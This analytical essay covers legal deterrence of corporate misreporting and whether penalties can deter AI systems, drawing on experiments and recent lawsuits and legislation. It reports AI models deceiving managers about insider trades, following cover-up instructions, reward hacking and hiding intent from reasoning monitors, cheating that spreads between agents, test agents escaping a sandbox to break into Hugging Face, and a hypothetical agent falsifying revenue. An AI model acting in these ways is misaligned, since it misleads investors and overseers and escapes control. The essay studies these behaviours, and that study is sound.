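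Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, followed the boards of companies on India's National Stock Exchange. The share of independent directors leaving in a year rose from 10.2 to 13.9 per cent when the law changing their liability took effect, then fell to 8.6 per cent the next year. Departures of inside directors, whose liability had not changed, did not rise significantly. Many of the independent directors who left gave up every such post they held.

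Directors with qualifications in accounting, finance or law were less likely than others to leave before the reform, but became more likely to leave after it. Directors were also more likely to leave companies that had broken the exchange's listing rules or worked in corrupt industries, where supervision was presumably most useful. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimate from share price movements when companies replaced directors that the reform lowered firm value by 1.16 per cent, or about $11 million for the average company in their sample. This estimate measures the loss investors expected, which may differ from the companies' eventual loss.

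The reform had benefits too. Directors who often missed meetings became more likely to leave, and those who stayed attended more regularly. India changed other board rules in 2014, including adding a requirement for at least one woman director, but Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen found that these changes did not explain the departures.

Indian directors had more to fear than American ones. Few had insurance, and the law barred companies from indemnifying them for wrongdoing and capped their pay. They also could not easily tell what diligence required, which gave even careful directors a reason to resign. *The Inconsistent Adjudication of Independent Directors' Liability* (Sethuraman and Kothari, 2024) describes two conflicting lines of decisions by the regulator and the appeals tribunal.

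Sweden's 2015 reform exposed directors of financial institutions to personal penalties of up to €5 million for breaches of regulation. According to the law firm Setterwalls, participants in the public debate pointed out that this maximum far exceeded the criminal fines for related offences, and that even a fraction of it could ruin a person. At private financial institutions, the directors who joined after the reform were older and less experienced than those they replaced, and held fewer other directorships. Directors' pay rose, earnings became less volatile, and the institutions moved further from default.

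Depositors and taxpayers benefit when banks are further from default. Steadier earnings are harder to judge, because a bank can achieve them by taking fewer risks or by smoothing its accounts. Caution also has drawbacks in other industries. Huang and colleagues cite research that found American companies innovated more when the threat of shareholder suits declined.

Higher pay weakens deterrence less than insurance does, because directors receive it whether or not they misbehave, and it does not reduce the penalty.

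### How much of this applies to CEOs and CFOs

Executives are probably less likely than independent directors to resign over a rise in liability. A director who earns $50,000 a year from a part-time seat may resign if the expected cost of liability rises by $30,000, but for a CFO earning $1 million the same rise is 3 per cent of pay. The CFO also controls the accounts and can reduce the risk by reporting honestly, while an independent director relies on what the executives choose to reveal.

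Liability might even improve the choice of executives if it deters people who expect to bend the rules more than it deters honest ones. But honest candidates may also fear being blamed for someone else's fraud, particularly at a troubled company that badly needs a good CFO. India's managing directors were already liable before 2014, and companies still filled those posts, but that doesn't show who turned them down.

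In 2001 Nevada reduced the liability of both officers and directors. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite an earlier study by Donelson and Yust, which found that the value of affected companies then fell and restatements rose. If liability had mainly been keeping good people from serving, one would expect value to have risen. But because the law covered both groups, the study cannot separate the executives' response from the directors'.

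### How to recognise displacement

A regulator that sees discretionary accruals fall should check whether other signs of managed profit have fallen too.

| What to check | Sign of real improvement | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Results just above a target | Fewer companies report them | As many companies report them, with smaller discretionary accruals |
| Research, advertising and maintenance | Spending follows the approved budget | Spending drops late in the quarter and rebounds in the next |
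| Production | It grows in line with sales | Inventory grows much faster than sales |
| Prices and credit terms | They stay steady through the quarter | Discounts or easier terms bring sales forward in the final weeks |
| Later profit | It holds up | It falls after the company has narrowly met its targets |
| Board membership | Directors with accounting expertise stay | They leave, especially from companies with poor compliance records |

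Each sign of displacement can have an innocent cause. A company may build up inventory before a product launch or cancel research that has failed. Several signs together are harder to dismiss, especially if executives are selling stock while praising the company's prospects.

Regulators can compare hundreds of companies, but a board can find out why its own company changed its research plans. It can compare the research budget it approved with what the company spent, and ask who postponed a project and when. If the project had a technical problem, the research staff should have a record of it from before the finance department asked for the delay.

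## Whether a threatened penalty can deter an AI system

An AI system that prepares a company's accounts has no pay, savings, career or liberty to lose. So in the condition p × f > G, the penalty f is zero for the system itself, however large the fine, unless someone has built the system to count a penalty as a loss. In experiments, however, some AI systems do behave differently when their instructions mention a penalty, but they respond unreliably, and the penalty usually falls on a company.

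Most of these systems are large language models. Developers train them first to predict text and then to follow instructions that users write in a prompt. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by entering figures in a ledger or ordering supplies.

### What an AI system has to lose

American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so nobody can sue one, fine it or charge it with a crime. Legislators could change that, as they did for companies. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers how a court might find a guilty mind in software. The court could attribute the intentions of a system's developers or owners to the system, as courts attribute employees' intentions to a company. But prosecutors can already charge a developer who intended the crime, and if nobody intended it, there is no intention to attribute. Legislators could also create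 AI offences that require no guilty mind.

Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI, as developers now build it, would probably not change its behavior. They describe a program called Random Darknet Shopper, which received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend online as part of an art project. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the Ecstasy. The seizure may have worried the artists, but it would not have led the program to shop differently.

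Giving the system money to lose would not be enough. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, point out that machines maximise whatever their designers program them to maximise, which is often not money. A parole algorithm may minimise reoffending, and a surgical robot may maximise successful operations. A fine can affect such a machine only if its designers convert the fine into the machine's own terms. If w is the weight that the designers give to penalties, the deterrence condition becomes

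w × p × f > G

Suppose an accounting system picks the option with the highest expected profit. A false report would add $2 million but carries a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $3 million. A system that gives penalties full weight reports honestly. One that gives them half weight counts the expected penalty as $1.5 million, which is less than the gain, and misreports. A system that gives penalties no weight misreports however large the penalty is.

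The law determines f and influences p, but the company or its software supplier chooses w, so a threatened penalty can affect the system only if it first influences that choice. Lemley and Casey give several reasons why the company or supplier may choose badly: they may expect someone else to pay, their programmers may ignore the legal department, and nobody can predict well what a jury would award for harm that a machine caused.

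Deterrence also depends on the offender's concern for the future. An officer-and-director bar hurts a CFO most when they expect many more years of senior pay. Being switched off is a comparable loss for an AI system only if its developers have built it to avoid being switched off. Building it that way to create deterrence would be dangerous, because the system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, like the CFO in the worked example who stood to lose less from a cover-up than from an admission.

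Copying also makes AI systems harder to deter. If 500 companies use copies of the same model and one copy falsifies accounts, deleting it leaves 499 copies with the same tendencies. Lemley and Casey call permanent shutdown the "robot death penalty" and think courts should order it rarely, since it also destroys whatever the system did well. Shutting down a dangerous machine protects the public, but it doesn't deter the other machines. But a manufacturer can often send a software correction to every copy in use, so a single court order could change all 500 copies in a way that no court could change 500 CFOs.

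Destroying a system costs its owner money, and Abbott and Sarch accept that this could deter developers, owners and users. The threat would then work much like a fine on a company, and could also hurt innocent people who own or rely on the system. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI directly is not justified, because modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption. The economic paper *Liability for Robots* also assumes that robots do not respond to threats of legal liability.

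### Whether rights or built-in obedience would help

Making an AI system a legal person could weaken deterrence by shielding the people responsible for it from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). A company might, for example, set up its reporting system as a legal person with $10,000 in the bank. If investors who lost $20 million could sue only the system, they would recover at most $10,000, and the executives who chose it would pay nothing. Legislators could require the system to hold more capital or buy insurance, but then whoever provided the money would bear the loss.

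In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems that have their own goals the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They are concerned with future systems powerful enough to fight humans for control. Without these rights, such a system and the people around it might each have reason to strike first. If the system could trade with people and keep what it earned, it would have something to lose from a conflict.

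This proposal is poorly suited to company accounts. Property matters to a system only if it has lasting goals that money can help it achieve, and an accounting agent mostly pursues the goal in its current prompt. The copy that lies would also have to be the one that loses the property. The objection from Bryson and her co-authors is strongest when the system is a company's tool, as today's accounting software is. Salib and Goldstein's argument would be stronger for a system that acted on its own behalf.

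In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues rely less on threats, arguing that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions and that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. Such an agent would refuse to enter a false figure whatever the values of p and f. Abbott and Sarch also suggest that programming a system to obey the law from the start may work better than making it respond to a conviction.

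They warn that this is harder when the law sets a general standard rather than a simple rule. It is fairly easy to program a car to stop at a red light, but harder to program it to stop there unless there is an emergency. Accounting depends heavily on general standards. An agent can refuse to invent a customer, but it may not be able to tell whether 3 per cent is a fair estimate of the share of bills that will go unpaid. Even an agent built to follow the law would need someone to check its estimates.

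### What models do when a prompt mentions a penalty

In an early experiment in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under pressure to perform while managing investments for an imaginary firm. The model received an inside tip, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager. Strong prohibitions in the prompt made the deception less common but did not end it, as Okamoto, Erol and Erol note in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the model may only have been continuing the story in its prompt rather than forming its own plan to deceive.

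The next year, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues asked models to play the chief executive of a financial company who could misuse customers' assets to pay its debts. They reported in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) that expected profit and regulation influenced the models in the directions economic theory predicts, though more strongly in some models than in others.

Models can also reproduce deterrence by imitating people. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models profiles of 10,000 imaginary people and asked what each person would do in a situation such as a chance to shoplift. The likely punishment was described at six levels. Simulated crime rose sharply when the prompt indicated that people rarely got into trouble, and it fell as the punishment became harsher. But the person in the profile faced the punishment, and the model only predicted that person's choice. The six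 levels also mixed the chance of punishment with its severity, so the result cannot show which mattered more.

#### When a small fine makes things worse

Okamoto and colleagues varied both the chance of an audit and the size of the fine. Twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, chose a supplier of toner cartridges for a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no penalty. The others described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine.

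Under Becker's formula, the smallest fine cannot deter anyone, because it equals the saving and the audit might not happen. The middle fine deters if the chance of paying it is above 50 per cent, and the largest if that chance is above 33 per cent. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. According to the command, the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. The neutral statement was only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases.

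| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the command every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, only 34 per cent of the time with a small fine, and every time with a large one. This fits neither a calculating offender, who would have disobeyed when the prompt mentioned no fine, nor someone who always obeys. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late.

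The effect was far from universal. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, always obeyed the command, whether or not the prompt mentioned the small fine. Each figure also comes from at most 25 runs, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. Choosing an uncertified supplier after the neutral statement is arguably a lesser fault, since the statement does not say what the regulation requires. But Gemini fell from 100 to 34 per cent under the explicit command, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

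News of enforcement had a stronger effect than the terms of the small fine. In prompts with the neutral statement and the small fine, adding that a peer company had paid a penalty raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 per cent. Companies also respond to enforcement against others in their industry.

Instructions from inside the company could cancel the effect of a threatened fine. When the prompt included a board policy of minimising costs, five of the models most sensitive to penalties chose a certified supplier in no more than 4 per cent of runs, whatever the size of the fine. An employee's urgent deadline reduced the rate to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when the fine was small.

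In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, and the assistant had instructions in its prompt to be careful with the company's money. A model that compared the fine with the saving was doing a calculation for the company, as a human purchasing clerk might. The experiment shows that a threat to a company can influence a model's choices, but not that the model had any stake of its own.

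An agent told to reach a profit target might treat the penalties for misreporting in the same way. Official sanctions alone were too small to deter the CFO in the worked example. An agent that knew this might be more willing to misreport than one that knew only that the law forbids it. For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of penalties out of the prompt.

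#### False records and repeat offenders

*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing false accounts. Seven models filled in records, including tax forms and album sales figures, from facts that the researchers supplied. When the prompt hinted at a company reporting practice that conflicted with the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2 to 24.8 per cent. Changing what the model or others stood to gain or lose had no consistent effect. Telling the models that they were being evaluated tended to reduce false records, but only weakly. Evaluation is a weaker pressure than a threat of punishment, so this result is an incomplete test of deterrence.

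In another experiment, the agents themselves received the penalties. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town in which ten agents, all using the Grok model, could punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. In one set of runs, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the software sanctioned the offender as soon as it confirmed the report. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, typically within an hour of simulated time. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended.

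One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of those sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty to avoid. This fits Lemley and Casey's prediction for a system that gives a penalty no weight, but it is weak evidence about agents with ordinary instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had also designed the alternative they were testing, a system that blocks crimes in advance, so they had an interest in the outcome of the comparison.

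### How training differs from a threat

Models can behave very differently in the same situation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models were told to protect a company's profits, even if that meant helping to cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. The four that resisted were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2. Since the models faced the same scenario, the difference probably reflects how their developers trained them.

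In one common form of training, a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call a deduction from the score a penalty, but the training can work without the model expecting or disliking it. Training is closer to changing a CFO's character than to making a legal threat, which changes the consequences the CFO expects from dishonesty.

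| | Legal threat to an executive | Penalty stated in a prompt | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The cost the executive expects | The information the model works from | The model itself |
| What it requires | An executive who foresees the loss and cares about it | A model that responds to the wording | A developer who can detect and score the behaviour |
| How long it lasts | As long as the executive believes it | As long as it stays in the model's instructions | Until further training alters the model |

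Training can have effects that later instructions do not remove. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared how much money differently trained versions of a model would put into a fund that tracks American shares. The version with the strongest ethical training invested the least, even when the prompt told it to seek risk. The models are now old, and the study tested investing rather than reporting, but the result suggests that training could make a system cautious in a way that a hurried manager could not easily undo.

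Training also acts only on what the scorer can see, a weakness familiar from company accounts. Many models write out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads it can detect cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which researchers made such a monitor part of the training score. Under heavy training, agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

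A company that punished staff for expressing doubts by email would soon see fewer such emails, but its accounts might be no more accurate. Similarly, an AI system's reasoning is useful evidence when it mentions cheating, and penalizing the mention can destroy that evidence.

Leaving the reasoning out of the score may not prevent this. Another study that Vaid cites found concealment even when the penalty applied only to the model's final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

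Developers can also reward the wrong behaviour without realising it. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. Whenever the drone left the circle, they treated this as a failure, switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone then began to turn away from the centre when it neared the edge, because leaving the circle was the quickest way back to the centre.

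### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies may soon have several agents working on the same accounts, each able to see what the others have done. Vaid tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, using programming problems rather than accounting tasks. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

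Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34 per cent) also cheated. The code that had passed the test stayed in the record after the reviewer's decision.

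However, an agent whose work the reviewer rejects loses only the acceptance and faces no further penalty, like an executive who only has to repay the gain. The 34 per cent figure therefore shows that detection without a penalty failed to stop many agents, but it does not measure how they would respond to a penalty.

In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw an accepted cheat, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible "was penalized". Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but the reversal alone may have caused the drop. Agents were also not told what the penalty was or that others would face it. Most of them still copied the cheat, whereas misreporting among companies did not spread when the SEC or shareholders acted against the first offender.

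Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent once the record showed it as accepted. In a separate experiment with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

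An agent's experience had less effect after its conversation ended. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A penalty's effect might fade in the same way, so a sanction in one conversation may have little effect on an agent that starts the next quarter's accounts in a new one.

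The lesson for a finance department is to control what its agents can see as well as what they submit. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes checks the agents cannot see, and making sure warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid leaves testing that to future research.

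## Which people answer for a false report made by an AI system

An AI agent has nothing to lose, so a legal threat has to deter the people who use it, sign for its figures or sell it. Securities law already applies to most of them. But its heaviest penalties depend on what a person knew, and when an agent keeps the books, perhaps nobody knew they were false.

### An agent that books a sale early

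Suppose an equipment maker has told investors to expect annual revenue of $400 million, and with a few days left in the year it has recorded $396 million. The CFO has told the AI agent that closes the books to make sure the company reaches its target. The agent records a $4 million order as shipped on December 31, although the machines don't leave the factory until January 3. Nobody checks the entry. The CEO and CFO sign both certificates, and the CFO receives a $300,000 bonus for reaching the target. That summer the true shipping date comes out, the company restates its accounts and the share price falls.

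The error is only 1 per cent of revenue, but it is probably material. SEC staff have advised since 1999 that a small misstatement can be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations.

#### The CEO and CFO

If the CFO told the agent to move the sale, the CFO committed ordinary fraud with the agent as a tool. The agent's logs would contain the instruction, so proof might be easier than in the HealthSouth case, where prosecutors had few documents tying Scrushy to the false entries. If the agent pointed out the January shipping date and the CFO approved the entry anyway, the SEC could argue severe recklessness.

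Liability is hardest to establish when neither officer knew the report was false. Telling an agent to reach a target is not the same as telling it to lie, and managers give human staff the same instruction every quarter. Unless there is evidence that the officers deliberately avoided the truth, they lack the scienter that section 10(b) requires and the knowledge that Section 906 requires. Delegating the books to an agent lowers p for the officers in the condition p × f > G but leaves G unchanged, because they receive the bonus whoever made the entry.

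The SEC could still charge the officers with carelessness under Rule 13a-14, though it has never brought a case based only on a careless certification. It would have a stronger case over what the officers certified about the company's controls. Companies must keep accounting controls good enough to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. One basic control is that whoever makes an entry should not also approve it, and this agent did both. An officer who certified the controls without asking who checked the agent's work would find that hard to defend. The SEC can also charge executives with causing a company's bookkeeping and control failures without alleging fraud, as it did at Key Tronic.

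Two audit regulators have focused mainly on human supervision of AI. Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, reported in July 2024 that audit firms still held the person using an AI tool responsible for the work. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council issued guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits. It also found that the country's six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. These documents do not change who is liable, but they make it harder for an executive to argue that nobody expected a human to check the AI's work.

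The bonus is the easiest thing to recover. Rule 10D-1 would require the company to take back the whole $300,000, because the CFO would have earned none of it on the correct figures. Section 304 is less certain to apply because it requires misconduct, and it is unclear whether software can commit any. The SEC would probably have to identify a person who had failed to supervise the agent.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the company used the false accounts to sell new shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the officers who signed the offering documents without having to prove that those officers intended to deceive or were reckless. The officers must prove that they were not at fault, but for audited figures they need to show only that they had no reasonable grounds for doubt. Insurance would usually pay any settlement.

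#### The company

Investors who bought existing shares on the market have to prove that the company itself had scienter. Courts usually look for an employee whose state of mind they can attribute to the company. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that an extreme falsehood might be enough to show the company's scienter without a named culprit. Its example was General Motors announcing sales of a million sport utility vehicles when it had sold none, which is a far more extreme falsehood than a $4 million order with the wrong date.

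If a human controller had moved the sale to protect a bonus, some courts would have attributed the controller's intent to the company. If an AI agent moved it, there may be no intent to attribute, so automating the job could reduce what the company owes investors.

The SEC does not need to prove scienter to charge the company with filing a false report, keeping inaccurate books or having poor controls. Under section 11, the company is also liable to buyers of new shares even if it was careful. Shareholders bear the cost of all these penalties, so the effect on the CFO depends on the board.

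#### The staff who deployed the agent

An SEC rule forbids anyone from falsifying a company's books or causing someone else to do so, and the SEC has long held that the rule does not require intent. An engineer who switched off a check so that an AI agent could finish on time might have caused the agent's false entry, but an engineer who only connected the agent to the ledger probably did not.

The controller is more exposed to liability, because the CFO is likely to want the controller to sub-certify figures that no employee prepared. This could be useful, since a controller who must sign for an AI agent's work has good reason to demand a list of every large entry it made in the last week of the year.

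#### The developer

Investors have almost no claim against the company that built the agent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors cannot sue people who merely assist a securities fraud, and in 2008 it rejected a suit against suppliers that had allegedly helped a cable company inflate its revenue. The SEC can pursue those who assist, but it must show that they acted knowingly or recklessly. A developer with thousands of customers does not know about a late shipment at one of them.

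The equipment maker could sue the developer for selling a defective product. Software contracts often limit such claims to the fees the customer has paid, so a company that paid $200,000 a year might recover no more than that after a restatement that cost it millions. A customer would have a stronger case if the developer's tests had shown the agent falsifying records to meet targets and the developer hadn't told customers.

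### Judging AI by what it does

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two changes that would make liability depend less on anyone's state of mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use AI would have to meet a standard of reasonable care, even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor.

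Ayres and Balkin argue that lenient standards exist to protect human freedom. If speakers were liable for every honest mistake, many would say less, so American law sometimes protects them unless they knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Fear of liability does not make software say less, so Ayres and Balkin conclude that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

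Although the examples come from defamation and copyright, the approach carries over fairly directly to company accounts. A court would ask whether a reasonable finance department would let an AI agent pursue a revenue target with nobody checking the entries. In Vaid's experiments, agents tailored their code to faulty tests despite instructions not to, so a company could hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable. Investors could then win without identifying an employee who was at fault.

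The approach would have less effect on the officers. They most resemble a person who asks a chatbot about someone and publishes the answer. Ayres and Balkin would hold that person to the ordinary rules of defamation and a duty to take reasonable steps to check the answer. By analogy, a CEO who published unchecked accounts would be careless but not guilty of a Section 906 crime.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal faces two obstacles. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that section 10(b) does not cover carelessness, so Congress would have to change the statute. The argument about freedom is also weaker when people are liable for the software's errors. A CFO who feared a fraud suit over every error might stop using an agent that made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. The rules on books and controls already apply an objective standard with lighter penalties, and enforcing them more often would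 achieve part of what Ayres and Balkin want.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective test, which weighs several factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. An agent that recorded sales early every quarter and disguised the entries would presumably be more likely to meet that test than one that misread a shipping date once.

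In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and religious endowments have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such person. In company reporting, the CEO and CFO already fill that role, and the difficulty is proving what they knew.

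### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault.

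The Assembly approved the bill 78 to 0 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 would do little for investors in the equipment maker. A CFO who claims not to have known about the false entry is denying something the investors have to prove, and they must still prove it under AB 316. In addition, most shareholder suits rely on federal law, and a state cannot change the defences to a federal claim.

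The law could matter more in a dispute between the company and its software supplier. Neither could blame the agent, so each would have to show what the other did wrong. The supplier would point to the revenue target and the missing check, and the company would point to any warning the supplier failed to give.

### Whom California sued over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for parties the state may identify later. It names no executive or engineer.

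Bonta treats the break-in as OpenAI's own act. In the complaint, he rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because he alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This wording fits California's AB 316, which leaves defendants free to argue about foreseeability, but the suit itself rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

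Part of the case concerns false statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet by its own account learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

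California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties from each defendant found responsible. The penalties would be $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each customer who received a misleading assurance as a violation, the total could reach billions of dollars. OpenAI's executives will owe none of this money unless the state adds individuals to the case.

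In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five OpenAI entities (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, and accuses Altman of ignoring safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Public claims about a product are easier to connect to a chief executive than a monitoring failure inside a research department is.

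### Whether AI executives should certify safety

Under Section 302, officers of a listed AI company such as Anthropic certify everything in its periodic reports, including the accounts, but not the conduct of its models. A CEO who knowingly approves a false statement about the company's safeguards in one of these reports could therefore be liable if the statement mattered to investors. The certificate does not cover a false claim in a safety report on the company's website, or a dangerous model that the company has described accurately.

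#### The certificate California dropped

An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 included a requirement for AI developers similar to Section 906. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification.

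Opponents of the bill said that developers could go to prison for mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes how the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted this claim. The claim was largely wrong, because people commit perjury in California only if they state as true something they know is false. But the bill required developers to judge what a model might be able to do, and an executive could reasonably worry that a prosecutor would later mistake a bad forecast for a lie.

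In August 2024 the bill's sponsors agreed to remove the perjury penalty and rename the certificates "statements of compliance", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month.

#### What the current laws require

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in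 damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

Legislators weakened that prohibition before passing it. They exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in $1 million in less than two hours.

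New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Neither law requires an executive to personally certify the company's safety claims. This fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state proposals up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

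#### Who would sign under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require signatures, but not from the developer's executives. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor would certify the results. The very largest would also hire a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, a senior person at that organisation would certify that its report was accurate and left out nothing material.

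The developer would have to describe how it planned to correct any problems, but no officer would have to sign that description. The company could owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in its response. The verifiers would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Only these outside verifiers would sign, although the developer's executives know more and decide whether to release the model. In company reporting, the CEO and CFO sign as well as the auditor.

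Under the bill, individuals could face prison in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Knowingly signing a false Section 906 certificate carries the same maximum penalties. It is much easier to prove that an executive defied a written order than that the executive knew a safety claim was false.

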